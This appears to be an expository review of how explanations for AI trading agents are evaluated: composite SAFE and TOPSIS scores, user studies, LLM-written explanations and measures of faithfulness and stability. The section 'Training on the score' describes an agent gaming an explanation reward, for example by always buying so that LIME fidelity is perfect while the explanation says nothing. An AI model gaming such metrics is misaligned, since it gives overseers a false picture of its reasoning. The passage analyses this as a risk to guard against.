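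The SAFE framework began with separate metrics. According to Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti in *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, a 2025 paper specified them and a 2026 paper by Giudici and Kolesnikov merged them into one measurement. The merged score covers accuracy, explainability and robustness, but not fairness, the F in SAFE. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, describe fairness as less formalised than the other criteria and develop a separate metric for it.

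Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, set out the merged score in full. Each measure becomes a curve of $L$ points as the test gets harsher, for example as more features are removed. With $a_i$, $e_j$ and $r_k$ as points on the accuracy, explainability and robustness curves, the score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j,k} m(a_i, e_j, r_k)}{L^3}$$

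where $m$ is some kind of mean and the sum covers every combination of one point from each curve. If $m$ is the arithmetic mean, the score is simply the average height of the three curves.

They applied four versions to two models that classify German loan applicants, using 300 applicants as test cases. The quadratic mean squares the values before averaging them, which gives high values more weight. TOPSIS is based on distances from a best and a worst case. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals.

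| Version | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) |
| Quadratic mean | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357–0.406) | 0.415 (0.394–0.438) |

The random forest scores higher in every version, so a firm choosing between the models would get the same answer from any of them. A supervisor who sets a pass mark must also fix the formula, because the result can depend on it. If the mark were 0.6, logistic regression would pass with the arithmetic or quadratic mean and fail with the other two versions.

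The intervals are a strength of this work. Sokolov and colleagues redraw the test cases at random 2,000 times and recalculate all three measures on each draw, because an unusual draw can affect several measures at once. A model passes if its whole interval lies above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and otherwise remains undecided. In a simulated system that checks an AI agent's actions before and after they happen, the combined score was 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847. Treating the errors of the two checks as independent would have raised the lower end to 0.773, so with a threshold of 0.77 the system would have passed instead of remaining undecided.

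### Ranking explainers with TOPSIS

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) can also compare the explainers themselves. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) use it to compare SHAP, LIME and Anchor. Anchor explains a prediction with a short list of conditions.

The method starts from a table in which $x_{ij}$ is the result of explainer $i$ on measure $j$. It rescales each column and multiplies it by a weight $w_j$:

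$$v_{ij} = w_j\,\frac{x_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_{ij}^2}}$$

It then invents two explainers, an ideal one with the best value in every column and an anti-ideal one with the worst. If $S_i^+$ is the straight-line distance from explainer $i$ to the ideal and $S_i^-$ its distance to the anti-ideal, the score is

$$C_i = \frac{S_i^-}{S_i^+ + S_i^-}$$

With equal weights, TOPSIS gives the explainer with values of 0.9 and 0.3 a score of 0.38 and the one with 0.6 and 0.6 a score of 0.62, although their arithmetic means are equal. The balanced explainer scores higher because TOPSIS rescales each column, which makes the same gap of 0.3 larger in the stability column, where the values are lower.

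Chatterjee and colleagues use scores to combine three explanations of each prediction rather than choosing one of them. They measure each explanation's complexity, stability and faithfulness, and use the resulting scores to weight the explainers in a combined ranking of features. A feature gets 1 point when an explainer ranks it first, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third, multiplied by that explainer's score. Their main aim was that the combined explanation should not be the worst on any measure. After trying eight scoring methods on five datasets, they judged TOPSIS one of the best.

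*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) combines many measures into a single score and uses it to choose the best explainer. Its finance example uses published results for four explainers of a neural network that classifies German loan applicants. It compares them on 23 measures, some technical and some from users' ratings. A procedure called CRITIC sets the weights from the data, giving more weight to a measure if the explainers differ widely on it and it overlaps little with the others. Ten methods, including TOPSIS, then rank the explainers, and in each ranking the best explainer gets 3 points, the next 2, the third 1 and the last none. SHAP received 29 points out of a possible 30, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9 and Integrated Gradients 2.

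The study then repeated this seemingly decisive ranking with twenty altered sets of weights. LIME came first in 81.5 per cent of the 200 runs and SHAP in only 15 per cent, and the study concludes that LIME is the more dependable choice. This conclusion is doubtful because the alteration adds the same amount to all 23 weights and then rescales them, so a large alteration makes them nearly equal. At both extremes, every weight lies between 0.036 and 0.050. LIME's lead therefore mostly shows that it wins when all the measures count about the same.

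A supporter of composite scores could reply that the reversal was found only because the weights were explicit. A committee that chose SHAP after reading 23 columns would have had no weights to vary. In the study's other two examples, the original winner stayed first in 98.5 and 94.3 per cent of runs.

### A composite without a formula

*Multi-Agent Explainable Trading System (MAETS)* (2026) uses a composite score designed for financial explanations, called Fidelity-Completeness-Understandability (FCU). The system has four reinforcement-learning agents, which cover company fundamentals, technical indicators, news sentiment and risk, and it explains their trades in writing, using SHAP. MAETS has an FCU score of 0.91, which is 68.5 per cent better than single-agent alternatives according to the abstract, so those must have scored about 0.54.

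The abstract does not give a formula for combining the three parts, so the 0.91 is hard to interpret. Under an equal average, a system with perfect fidelity and understandability but a completeness of 0.73 would get the same score as a system with 0.91 for all three. An investor who needs to know every major reason for a trade would much prefer the second system.

The financial results in the same abstract show why a formula matters. The abstract reports a Calmar ratio of 2.82, which readers can check by dividing the annual return of 31.6 per cent by the largest fall of 11.2 per cent. It also reports that MAETS has a Sharpe ratio of 1.74 and beats the best rival by "7.5 Sharpe points". Taken literally, this would give the rival a Sharpe ratio of −5.76 and an annual return of about 25.5 per cent, but a ratio that far below zero is impossible with a return that high. The lead may have been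 7.5 per cent or 0.075, but the wording is too unclear to tell, so the figure is unusable. Readers who know how a Sharpe ratio is calculated can catch this error, but they would not notice a similar one in the FCU score.

### Training on the score

A bank can also track a single number each time it retrains an agent, and look at the separate results when the number drops. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* proposes the SAFE measures for this kind of monitoring. A more ambitious use is to make the score part of the training. In its simplest form, the agent's reward becomes

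$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda E_t$$

where $E_t$ is an explanation score and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A profile cannot serve as a reward until someone combines it, because the training algorithm needs one number to maximise.

Wendimu (2025) tried rewards of this general kind with deep Q-networks in a master's thesis at Addis Ababa University, *Optimizing Explainable Deep Q-Learning via SHAP, LIME, & Policy Visualization*. In Cart Pole, LIME fidelity, which measures how well LIME's simple local model matches the agent, rose from 63.5 per cent for the ordinary agent to 87.2 per cent. The average reward also rose, from 130 to 190, so the agent did not become easier to explain by playing worse.

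The agent may have become easier to explain because it got better at the task, though. A weighted sum of the cart's and pole's positions and speeds is enough to keep the pole upright, so a well-trained agent may suit a linear explainer like LIME whatever reward it was trained on. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary agent that also averages 190. Wendimu also trained a trading agent and reports a return of 154.32 per cent and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4782, but the fidelity figures come from Cart Pole and are not evidence about trading.

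The general objection is that an agent can raise an explanation score without its explanations getting any better. For example, an agent might buy as much as it can every day, whatever the market does. LIME's fidelity would then be 100 per cent, because a linear model can fit a constant perfectly. The explanation would be empty, since no signal affects the orders. In a year like Portelli's test year, when the Dow rose by a third, this agent would also earn a good ordinary reward, so training might well produce it.

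Explainers can also reach a target without explaining well. *Explainability in action*, a study of models for health data, reports a fidelity of 1.000 for SHAP on all four datasets and between 0.79 and 0.89 for LIME. The study warns against concluding that SHAP is better, because its contributions for tree-based models add up to the output by design. An explainer that credited every order entirely to the cash balance could also make its contributions add up exactly.

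Defenders of training on a score reply that developers can hold some measures out of the reward and use them as a check, much as they test a trading agent on a year left out of its training data. A masking test run on the agent itself, for example, would catch the agent that always buys, because blanking out its supposedly most important feature would not change any of its orders.

The check depends on a good choice of held-out measure. A measure nearly identical to the target will rise with it even if the explanations are no better, and one uncorrelated with the target, like the two outliers in *DocXEval*, may stay flat even if the explanations improve. Developers would need a measure that works differently from the target but agreed with it reasonably well before training began. They would also have to report it separately, since including it in the score would make it part of the target.

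## The case for testing explanations on the people who use them

A computer can calculate masking tests, stability ratios and composite scores without showing the explanation to anyone. Supporters of a third view therefore consider all of these measures stand-ins. They argue that an explanation is good if it helps a particular person do a particular job better than they would without it.

Suppose risk managers have to decide whether to suspend an agent after a bad week. A SHAP chart is useful if managers who see it are better at suspending faulty agents and keeping sound ones running than managers who don't. If both groups decide equally well, the chart has added nothing, even if it has a high faithfulness score.

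The usual classification of such tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which sorts them by who takes part and what those people do. The examples in the last column apply this scheme to trading.

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The real users | Their real job | Risk managers decide whether to suspend an agent |
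| Human-grounded | Anyone, including laypeople | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the agent's next order, or pick the better of two explanations |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computed measure takes the place of a task | Software blanks out the highest-ranked features |

Computed measures are the cheapest way to evaluate explanations, but the furthest from the work people would use them for. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept them mainly when experiments with people have already validated that type of explanation, or when such experiments would be premature or unethical. Portelli never tested whether an agent with better masking results or more stable attributions is easier for anyone to predict or supervise. An explanation can easily score well on a computed measure and still be hard to use. For example, a decision tree with 500 leaves might reproduce every one of an agent's decisions,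 but few people could use it.

### Persuasive explanations

Xiong and colleagues, who built XRL-Bench around computed measures, reply that people can rate an explanation highly because it is persuasive. Raters who cannot see inside the network cannot check an explanation against it, so they can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. For example, "The agent bought because the price had dipped and the relative strength index was low" sounds like something a trader would say, so it would probably get good ratings even if the agent had ignored both signals.

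This is a good reason not to rely on people's opinions of an explanation. It is a much weaker objection to testing people on problems with known answers, because a persuasive but false explanation should then lead them to wrong answers.

An unfaithful explanation can pass a user test, though. If two indicators nearly always rise together and the explanation credits the wrong one, a trader can use it to predict the agent's orders correctly until the indicators diverge. That may happen in a crash, when correct predictions matter most. Masking tests are therefore still useful, even to supporters of human testing.

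### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave people a problem of this kind and also asked for their opinions, so the results show whether people's opinions match their performance. They asked people which reward an agent had been trained on, because training maximises reward over time. Earlier studies had mostly asked people to predict an agent's next action.

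They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman. One earned its reward by eating dots, another by eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third by staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Each of 100 participants then answered 16 questions, four for each of four explainers. Each question showed a position in the game and an explanation of one agent's decision there, and the participant chose which of the four goals that agent had. Because the researchers paired every position with all four agents, participants could not tell the goal from the position alone, and a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

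Participants also rated each explainer from 1 to 5.

| What the explainer showed | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| A forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
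| A saliency map of the screen | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per explainer, guessing would usually give an accuracy between about 21 and 29 per cent, so neither the sentences nor the saliency maps did clearly better than chance. The reward forecasts did, but mostly because of one goal. Participants identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5 per cent of the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards ahead. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecasts was close to chance.

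A developer who relied on the ratings would have misjudged which explanations helped. Participants felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but the sentences barely helped them. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest marks on all three scales, although the forecasts came second in accuracy.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was a useful guide to accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for answers marked "unconfident" to 60 per cent for those marked "very confident". (The five answers marked "very unconfident" were more accurate still, but five is too few to matter.) With the sentences, participants were very confident about 48 answers and got only 21 per cent of them right.

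The saliency maps misled people. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network associate different parts of the screen with the same goal. An analyst could make a similar mistake with a trading agent. Portelli's rankings use only the size of each attribution, not its sign, so an analyst who sees the lower Bollinger band at the top may assume that the agent buys cheap shares, when it may be selling them.

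The study was limited to one arcade game and to volunteers recruited online, who spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey. Several said the task or the explanations were confusing, and the study did not check partway through whether participants were still paying attention. Better instructions might have raised every figure in the table, but unclear instructions are less likely to explain why the same people did about twice as well with videos as with sentences or saliency maps.

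The mismatch between ratings and results has appeared before. Towers and colleagues describe two earlier studies, with different tasks, in which people also did poorly while feeling confident. They also cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

Their design would carry over to trading quite easily. A bank could train one agent to maximise its return, another to maximise its Sharpe ratio and a third with a heavy penalty on trading costs, then ask its risk managers to use the explanations to tell the agents apart. The success of the videos also suggests showing what the agent did on similar past days, a form of explanation that few researchers on trading agents have tried.

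### Putting the layers into words

Portelli combined computed measures with human ratings in a second experiment. The charts and tables from his four layers are hard to understand without technical training, so he used language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) to rewrite them as short explanations.

He chose 144 trading decisions, 48 from each market regime. For each decision, the prompt gave the model the market state, the agent's action and reward, a summary from each layer and a list of features the explanation could mention. He wrote prompts for novices and experts in five styles: a plain version, one with worked examples, one with a note on recent market history, one with both, and one with a question about what would have happened if a feature had been different. Running every combination of three models, two audiences and five styles on each decision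 would produce 4,320 explanations.

To check them for invented content, he counted the features that each text mentioned and computed a hallucination rate:

$$h = \frac{n_{\text{forbidden}}}{\max(1,\ n_{\text{total}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of feature mentions and $n_{\text{forbidden}}$ is the number that do not match the allowed list. A text with 20 mentions, two of them not on the list, gets a score of 0.1.

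The measure detects when a text credits a purchase to an indicator that is not on the allowed list, but it misses most other errors. If MACD is on the list, a text can say that MACD fell when it rose, give the wrong value, or claim that it caused an unrelated trade, and still get a perfect score of 0. A text that mentions no features also scores 0. Portelli acknowledges these gaps. Because the allowed list comes from the attributions, the measure also cannot detect an unfaithful attribution that the text repeats accurately.

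The hallucination rates ranged from 0.008, for GPT-4o writing for experts with the plain prompt, to 0.435, for Claude Sonnet 4 writing what-if explanations for novices. Worked examples and historical notes mostly increased hallucination in Portelli's results, although he writes that they tend to reduce it. The averages below cover the six combinations of model and audience.

| Prompt style | Average hallucination rate | Combinations with a higher rate than the plain prompt |
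|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | – |
| Worked examples | 0.12 | 4 of 6 |
| Historical note | 0.17 | 5 of 6 |
| Both | 0.18 | 5 of 6 |
| What-if | 0.18 | 6 of 6 |

Some of the increase may come from the measure. A historical note adds information to the prompt, and a text that repeats that information may use terms not on the allowed list. The measure would then count a correct statement as an invention.

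The results also give some support to the worry about persuasion. When GPT-5 wrote for novices, adding worked examples raised its reading-ease score from 54.7 to 65.5, but its hallucination rate also rose from 0.04 to 0.14. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, although Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures.

Another of his measures compares the tone of a text with whether the trade made money. Several combinations came close to a perfect result, but the prompt had already told the model how the trade turned out. An explanation written with that knowledge can also present a lucky purchase as a sensible one, and a trader could not read it before approving the order.

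Newer models have since replaced all three, so the hallucination rates are a poor guide to what a bank would get today. But using a newer model would not fix the measure.

### Seven cards and twelve participants

The user study had twelve participants. Portelli calls them novices, which is a little misleading, since five worked in financial services and seven made trading decisions at least once a week. They looked at seven cards, each with a chart followed by a description written by a language model. Six dealt with the agents, and one showed the history of the Dow. The descriptions covered whole charts, often spanning months of trading, so we can't judge their accuracy from the hallucination rates for texts about single decisions.

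Participants rated their agreement with statements about each card on a scale from 1 to 5. Portelli reports an average of 4.38 for clarity and 3.13 for trust, and concludes that readable text is not enough to make people confident in an agent. That conclusion is reasonable given the two averages, but the trust figure is hard to reconcile with the thesis's own appendix.

Only two of the cards had a statement that mentioned trust. The appendix gives full counts for one of them, and its ratings average 3.92. For the two together to average 3.13, the other would have to average about 2.3. But the appendix says most participants agreed with that statement too, so its average must be at least 2.75, which is what it would be if seven of the twelve agreed and the other five strongly disagreed. On the card with full counts, clarity averaged at most 4.17, so it exceeded trust by at most 0.25.

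The reported preferences are also inconsistent. According to the main text, eight of the twelve found the chart of the decision tree easier to understand than its description, but according to the appendix, nine found the two equally easy.

The best-known result is the same in both versions. When asked what they would want in a trading assistant, eleven of the twelve participants chose charts with text and one chose text alone. This is weaker evidence for the written explanations than it seems, because eight participants had already said they would want both before they saw any cards. Everyone also saw the chart before the text, so the text may have seemed helpful partly because they had already spent time on the chart.

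A more basic limitation is that participants never had to use the explanations. The questionnaire told them there were no right or wrong answers, and it did not ask them to predict a trade, spot a fault or choose an agent.

The introduction to the questionnaire described PPO as an algorithm that "tends to make steady, balanced decisions and avoids large swings", yet Portelli's PPO agent had by far the worst fall of the four agents in the test year. The first card was about this agent, and nine of the twelve participants agreed that they would trust its explanation in real trading. They may have had good reasons, since the card covered indicators, not risk. But if the introduction had misled them, nothing in the study would have revealed it. A question with a right answer, such as "Which of these agents would suit a cautious investor?", would have exposed the error.

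### Different readers, different tasks

Before the cards, participants sorted five kinds of information by importance. Half put feature importance in the two lowest categories, and only one put it in the highest. The plain-language summary ranked highest, with five participants putting it in the top category. Twelve people are too few to represent all investors, but most of the measures in the previous sections test feature attributions, which these participants considered less important than a plain-language summary of the decision.

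Other readers need different things from an explanation. *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, sets out the needs of each group that deals with financial models. The middle column below follows that report. The right column gives examples of tasks a bank could use to test whether an explanation meets each need.

| Reader | Need | A task with a right answer |
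|---|---|---|
| Trader or portfolio manager | To see quickly why the model recommends buying or selling | Predict the agent's next order |
| Risk manager | To know how decisions change under stress | Predict what the agent would do if prices fell by 10 per cent |
| Internal auditor | To document decisions and check that they comply with the rules | Find the trades in a log that broke a limit |
| Developer | To find out which features drive a prediction, and to fix faults | Find an input that a colleague has deliberately corrupted |
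| Investor | To understand a recommendation and the risks that come with it | Pick the agent that matches a stated appetite for risk |
| Regulator | To trace a decision and see its justification | Work out from the records why a harmful order went out |

An explanation could pass one of these tests and fail another, so no single set of weights would suit every reader. A profile of computed measures has a similar weakness if nobody has checked which measures matter to which reader.

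Wilson also warns that people often accept explanations uncritically, especially when the explanations match their existing beliefs. One proposed remedy, called evaluative AI, has the system present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one and defending it. A trader would see the case for selling Boeing next to the case for keeping it. Wilson notes that researchers have tried this only in medicine and maritime settings, and that it demands more effort from users, who may not have the time.

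The main drawback of human testing is its cost. Towers and colleagues paid their participants £5 each, or £500 in all. Auditors and risk managers are far more expensive, and a bank would need enough of them to tell skill from luck. It would also have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever it retrained the agent, while software can recalculate a masking test overnight. A bank could reasonably use computed measures to discard the worst explainers and have its staff test only the remaining few.

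### What regulators ask for

If a rule required an explanation score, banks would have to compute one whatever its merits. The most relevant recent guidance is a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets, which the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published on 25 May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026), the toolkit is non-binding and non-prescriptive, so it cannot require a firm to reach any particular score. It covers every type of AI system, from traditional machine learning to agents built on language models.

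A legal bulletin on Mondaq summarises what the toolkit tells supervisors to look at. Explainability and interpretability are among its principles, next to fairness and operational resilience. Supervisors should consider how complex a system is, how much harm it could do and how closely people oversee it. The toolkit distinguishes four levels of oversight:

- **Human-in-control:** the system only makes recommendations, and a person decides what to do with them.
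- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system acts only if a person approves.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts unless a person objects.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts without any human involvement.

These levels affect which test of an explanation makes sense. If a trader has to approve each order, the explanation must help the trader reject the bad ones in time. If the agent trades alone, nobody reads the explanation until afterwards, and it mainly helps someone find out what went wrong. Mondaq reports that the toolkit also notes that human overseers can rely too heavily on AI. A fair test would therefore include orders the agent got wrong and count how many of them the overseer approves with and without the explanation.

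Papers on explainable trading, such as Wilson's, also often cite the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. The Act applies these requirements to specific uses, not whole industries. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists uses such as judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not algorithmic trading. Wilson names finance as a high-risk domain before describing the requirements, so a reader could easily conclude that they apply to trading agents.

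A different EU law, the MiFID II directive, does cover algorithmic trading. It requires firms to have risk controls and keep records, and lets supervisors ask for a description of a firm's trading strategies. It does not set a minimum score for explanations. A regulator that wanted to set one would first have to choose a measure, and Wilson reports that finance has no generally accepted benchmark for the quality of explanations.

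## Whether faithful explanations are also stable ones

Evidence from games, image recognition and Portelli's four trading agents gives little support for using either faithfulness or stability as a substitute for the other. If the two always rose and fell together, a regulator could use one number to describe both. Stability would be the more convenient one to measure, because software can compare explanations with each other without finding out what the agent's decisions depend on.

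### How XRL-Bench measures them

XRL-Bench, the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, has four measures of faithfulness, all based on an explainer's ranking of the features. Two of them are AIM and AUM, the masking measures that Portelli borrowed. Let $a(x)$ be the agent's action in state $x$, and let $x_{(k)}$ be the same state with the $k$ highest-ranked of its $n$ features set to zero. Then, in essence,

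$$\mathrm{AIM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Pr\big[a(x_{(k)}) = a(x)\big]$$

AUM is the same average with the lowest-ranked features set to zero first. A good ranking gives a low AIM and a high AUM.

The other two measures, Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) and Prediction Gap on Unimportant features (PGU), leave every input in place and add a little random noise to some of them:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|$$

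Here $f$ is the model's output and $x'$ is the state with noise added to the $k$ highest-ranked features. For PGU, the noise is added to the lowest-ranked features instead. A good ranking gives a high PGI and a low PGU.

The toy policy sets the order to min(1, x₁ + 2x₂), where x₁ is the trend signal and x₂ is the dip signal. When both signals are 0.2, changing the dip signal by 0.05 changes the order by 0.1, while the same change to the trend signal changes it by 0.05. An explainer that ranks the dip signal first therefore gets a PGI twice its PGU. When both signals are 1, the noise leaves the order at its limit whichever signal it affects, so PGI and PGU are both zero whether the ranking is good or bad.

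PGI and PGU would suit a trading agent well because its orders are numbers, so software can directly measure how much they change. AIM and AUM require discrete actions to compare, such as Portelli's Buy, Hold and Sell labels. Portelli nevertheless used AIM and AUM and did not report PGI or PGU.

RIS, the measure of stability, ignores the agent's output. It also divides the change in each attribution by the attribution's original value, so features that hardly matter can dominate the result. Suppose two inputs each move by 1 per cent. The main signal's attribution goes from 0.500 to 0.505, and a negligible signal's goes from 0.001 to 0.002. RIS is then about 71, which suggests a very unstable explanation, although a reader would see the same main signal with almost the same value.

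### Results from the games

Xiong and colleagues tested seven explainers on four games whose states are lists of numbers, and five of those explainers on two games with images. The commercial basketball game, with 520 inputs and 52 actions, is the closest in size to a trading agent. The table compares it with Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs. Lower values are better in every column. DeepSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, while perturbation saliency and SARFA alter the inputs and record how the agent's preferences change.

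| Explainer | Lunar Lander, AIM | Lunar Lander, RIS | Basketball, AIM | Basketball, RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 2.646 | 0.214 | 1.023 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 2.623 | 0.337 | 1.261 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 3.134 | 0.326 | 1.419 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 2.800 | 0.323 | 1.465 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 2.871 | 0.215 | 1.901 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 4.878 | 0.364 | 1.357 |
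| SARFA | 0.388 | 6.408 | 0.361 | 1.071 |

In Lunar Lander, the faithful explainers are also the stable ones. The rank correlation between faithfulness (AIM) and stability (RIS) is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is 0.64 for Cart Pole, −0.14 for the basketball game and −0.18 for Flappy Bird. In the basketball game, TabularLIME almost ties for the best AIM but has the worst RIS, while SARFA has the second-best RIS but the second-worst AIM. With only seven explainers, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so only Lunar Lander shows a clear link.

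The RIS values also differ widely between games. DeepSHAP scores 1.261 in the basketball game and 21.104 in Cart Pole, so a regulator could not set one pass mark for every agent.

The faithfulness figures are also flawed. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features both by the size of each attribution and by its signed value, and reported whichever result was better. Perturbation saliency and SARFA produce only positive values, so their two rankings are identical, and only the other five explainers could benefit from this choice.

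Flappy Bird shows how the masking measures can fail. Its agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For six of the seven explainers, AIM was higher than AUM, so removing the supposedly important features did less harm than removing the unimportant ones. The paper's discussion reverses this comparison, but its table is clear. Xiong and colleagues connect the result with the imbalance between the two actions. If masking makes the agent do nothing, its action will usually match the original one, even if it has lost all the information it needs to play.

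### A perfectly stable explanation can be wrong

Suppose an explainer for the toy policy assigns attributions of 0.9 to the trend signal and 0.1 to the dip signal in every state, without examining the policy. Its attributions never change, so its RIS is 0, the best possible score. But when both signals are at 0.2, masking the trend signal reduces the order from 0.6 to 0.4, and masking the dip signal instead reduces it to 0.2, so the explainer is wrong to rank the trend signal higher.

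Integrated Gradients gives the two signals attributions of 0.2 and 0.4, which is the right order. If both signals rise by 10 per cent, the attributions rise to 0.22 and 0.44. This correct explanation therefore has a relative input stability (RIS) of 1, which is a worse score than that of the explanation that ignored the policy.

Changing the formula for stability does not help much. Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, describe two alternatives: a Lipschitz factor, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, and max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of the input. Both are zero, the most stable score possible, for an explanation that never changes.

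Gawantka and colleagues also discuss a criterion called separability, under which different inputs should not get identical explanations. This would catch the fixed explainer, but it would also penalise a correct one. As long as the toy policy's order is below its limit, the correct saliencies are always 1 and 2, because the policy reacts to its inputs in the same way throughout.

Sometimes a faithful explanation has to change suddenly. When both signals are at 0.33, the order is 0.99 and the saliencies are 1 and 2. When both are at 0.34, the order has reached its limit of 1 and the saliencies are zero. The RIS is 33, although saliency is accurate on both sides of the limit. Gawantka and colleagues quote one definition that makes an exception when the prediction also changes strongly, but here the order rises only from 0.99 to 1. Trading agents can have many such points, since Portelli limits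 each order to 100 shares.

### Why saliency looks so stable

Saliency was the most stable explainer for all four of Portelli's agents. The figures are median RIS values over the test period.

| Agent | SHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 1.325 | 1.066 | 1.066 | 0.565 |
| PPO | 1.059 | 1.026 | 1.044 | 0.563 |
| DDPG | 1.025 | 0.931 | 0.868 | 0.484 |
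| TD3 | 1.099 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.496 |

Much of this lead may come from the formula. If an agent's order is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, the saliency of each input is the size of its weight, which never changes, so saliency gets an RIS of 0. For the same agent, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference multiplies each weight by its input. A 2 per cent change in the inputs therefore changes the attributions by 2 per cent, and RIS is exactly 1. Portelli used a zero reference, and his medians for Integrated Gradients are all fairly close to 1.

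The medians also don't show the worst days. An explainer could have an RIS of 1 on most days and 50 on the rest, and its median would still be 1. A risk manager would care about the days at 50, especially if they came during a sell-off.

Since saliency is so stable, it matters whether it identifies the same features as the other explainers. Portelli compared the explainers' lists of top twenty features using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

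| Agent | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | SHAP and GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients and saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| DDPG | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| TD3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

For three of the four agents, the highest agreement is between Integrated Gradients and saliency. When all features are compared, however, SHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients closely match each other, while Portelli describes saliency as more weakly correlated. He gives no figure for this in the text, but in a related analysis he used each explainer's attributions to model returns. The feature weights from saliency had rank correlations of only −0.12 to 0.15 with those from the other three explainers, whose weights had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with each other. These correlations are between regression weights, so they are only indirect evidence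 about the attributions.

The top-twenty comparison makes saliency look more stable than it is, because τ ignores features that appear on only one of the lists. The two lists for A2C do, however, share at least ten of their twenty features, since without ties a τ of 0.82 is impossible with fewer.

But the top twenty features, the only ones compared, account for just 14 to 17 per cent of each agent's total saliency. Two explainers can therefore produce similar rankings of the top features and still have little in common across the full ranking.

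DDPG shows the opposite problem. SHAP and GradientSHAP agree almost perfectly over all features but have a τ of 0.09 for the top twenty. If many of the top features have nearly equal attributions, tiny differences can change their order. A trader who looked only at the order would then see two conflicting explanations, even though the attributions were almost the same.

### The masking results

Portelli's masking test should show whether the top-ranked features matter. The figures below are his logistic regression's accuracy in predicting the agent's Buy, Hold and Sell labels. The three masked columns average that accuracy over different numbers of masked features.

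| Agent | Nothing masked | Important first (AIM) | Random order | Unimportant first (AUM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| PPO | 0.540 | 0.429 | 0.504 | 0.541 |
| DDPG | 0.508 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| TD3 | 0.476 | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.513 |

AIM should be below the random figure and AUM above it, but only PPO shows this clearly. A2C has the same order, but its AIM and AUM are only 0.009 apart. For DDPG, masking the important features did less harm than masking features at random. For TD3, it even did slightly less harm than masking the unimportant ones.

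If the test used all 251 days, an accuracy near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. PPO's gap of 0.112 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Another strange result is that masking the important features of A2C, DDPG and TD3 made the regression more accurate, with TD3's accuracy rising from 47.6 to 51.8 per cent. A regression with hundreds of inputs can easily learn accidental patterns from its training days, and deleting some of those inputs then improves its predictions. TD3's regression also had little accuracy to lose, because always guessing Sell would have been almost as accurate. TD3's label was Sell on 45.4 per cent of days in the records for the decision trees.

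These results, including PPO's good one, therefore reflect the regression more than the agents. Portelli notes that the separation was weaker for the other three agents, but in his conclusions he reports the expected masking pattern without mentioning this exception.

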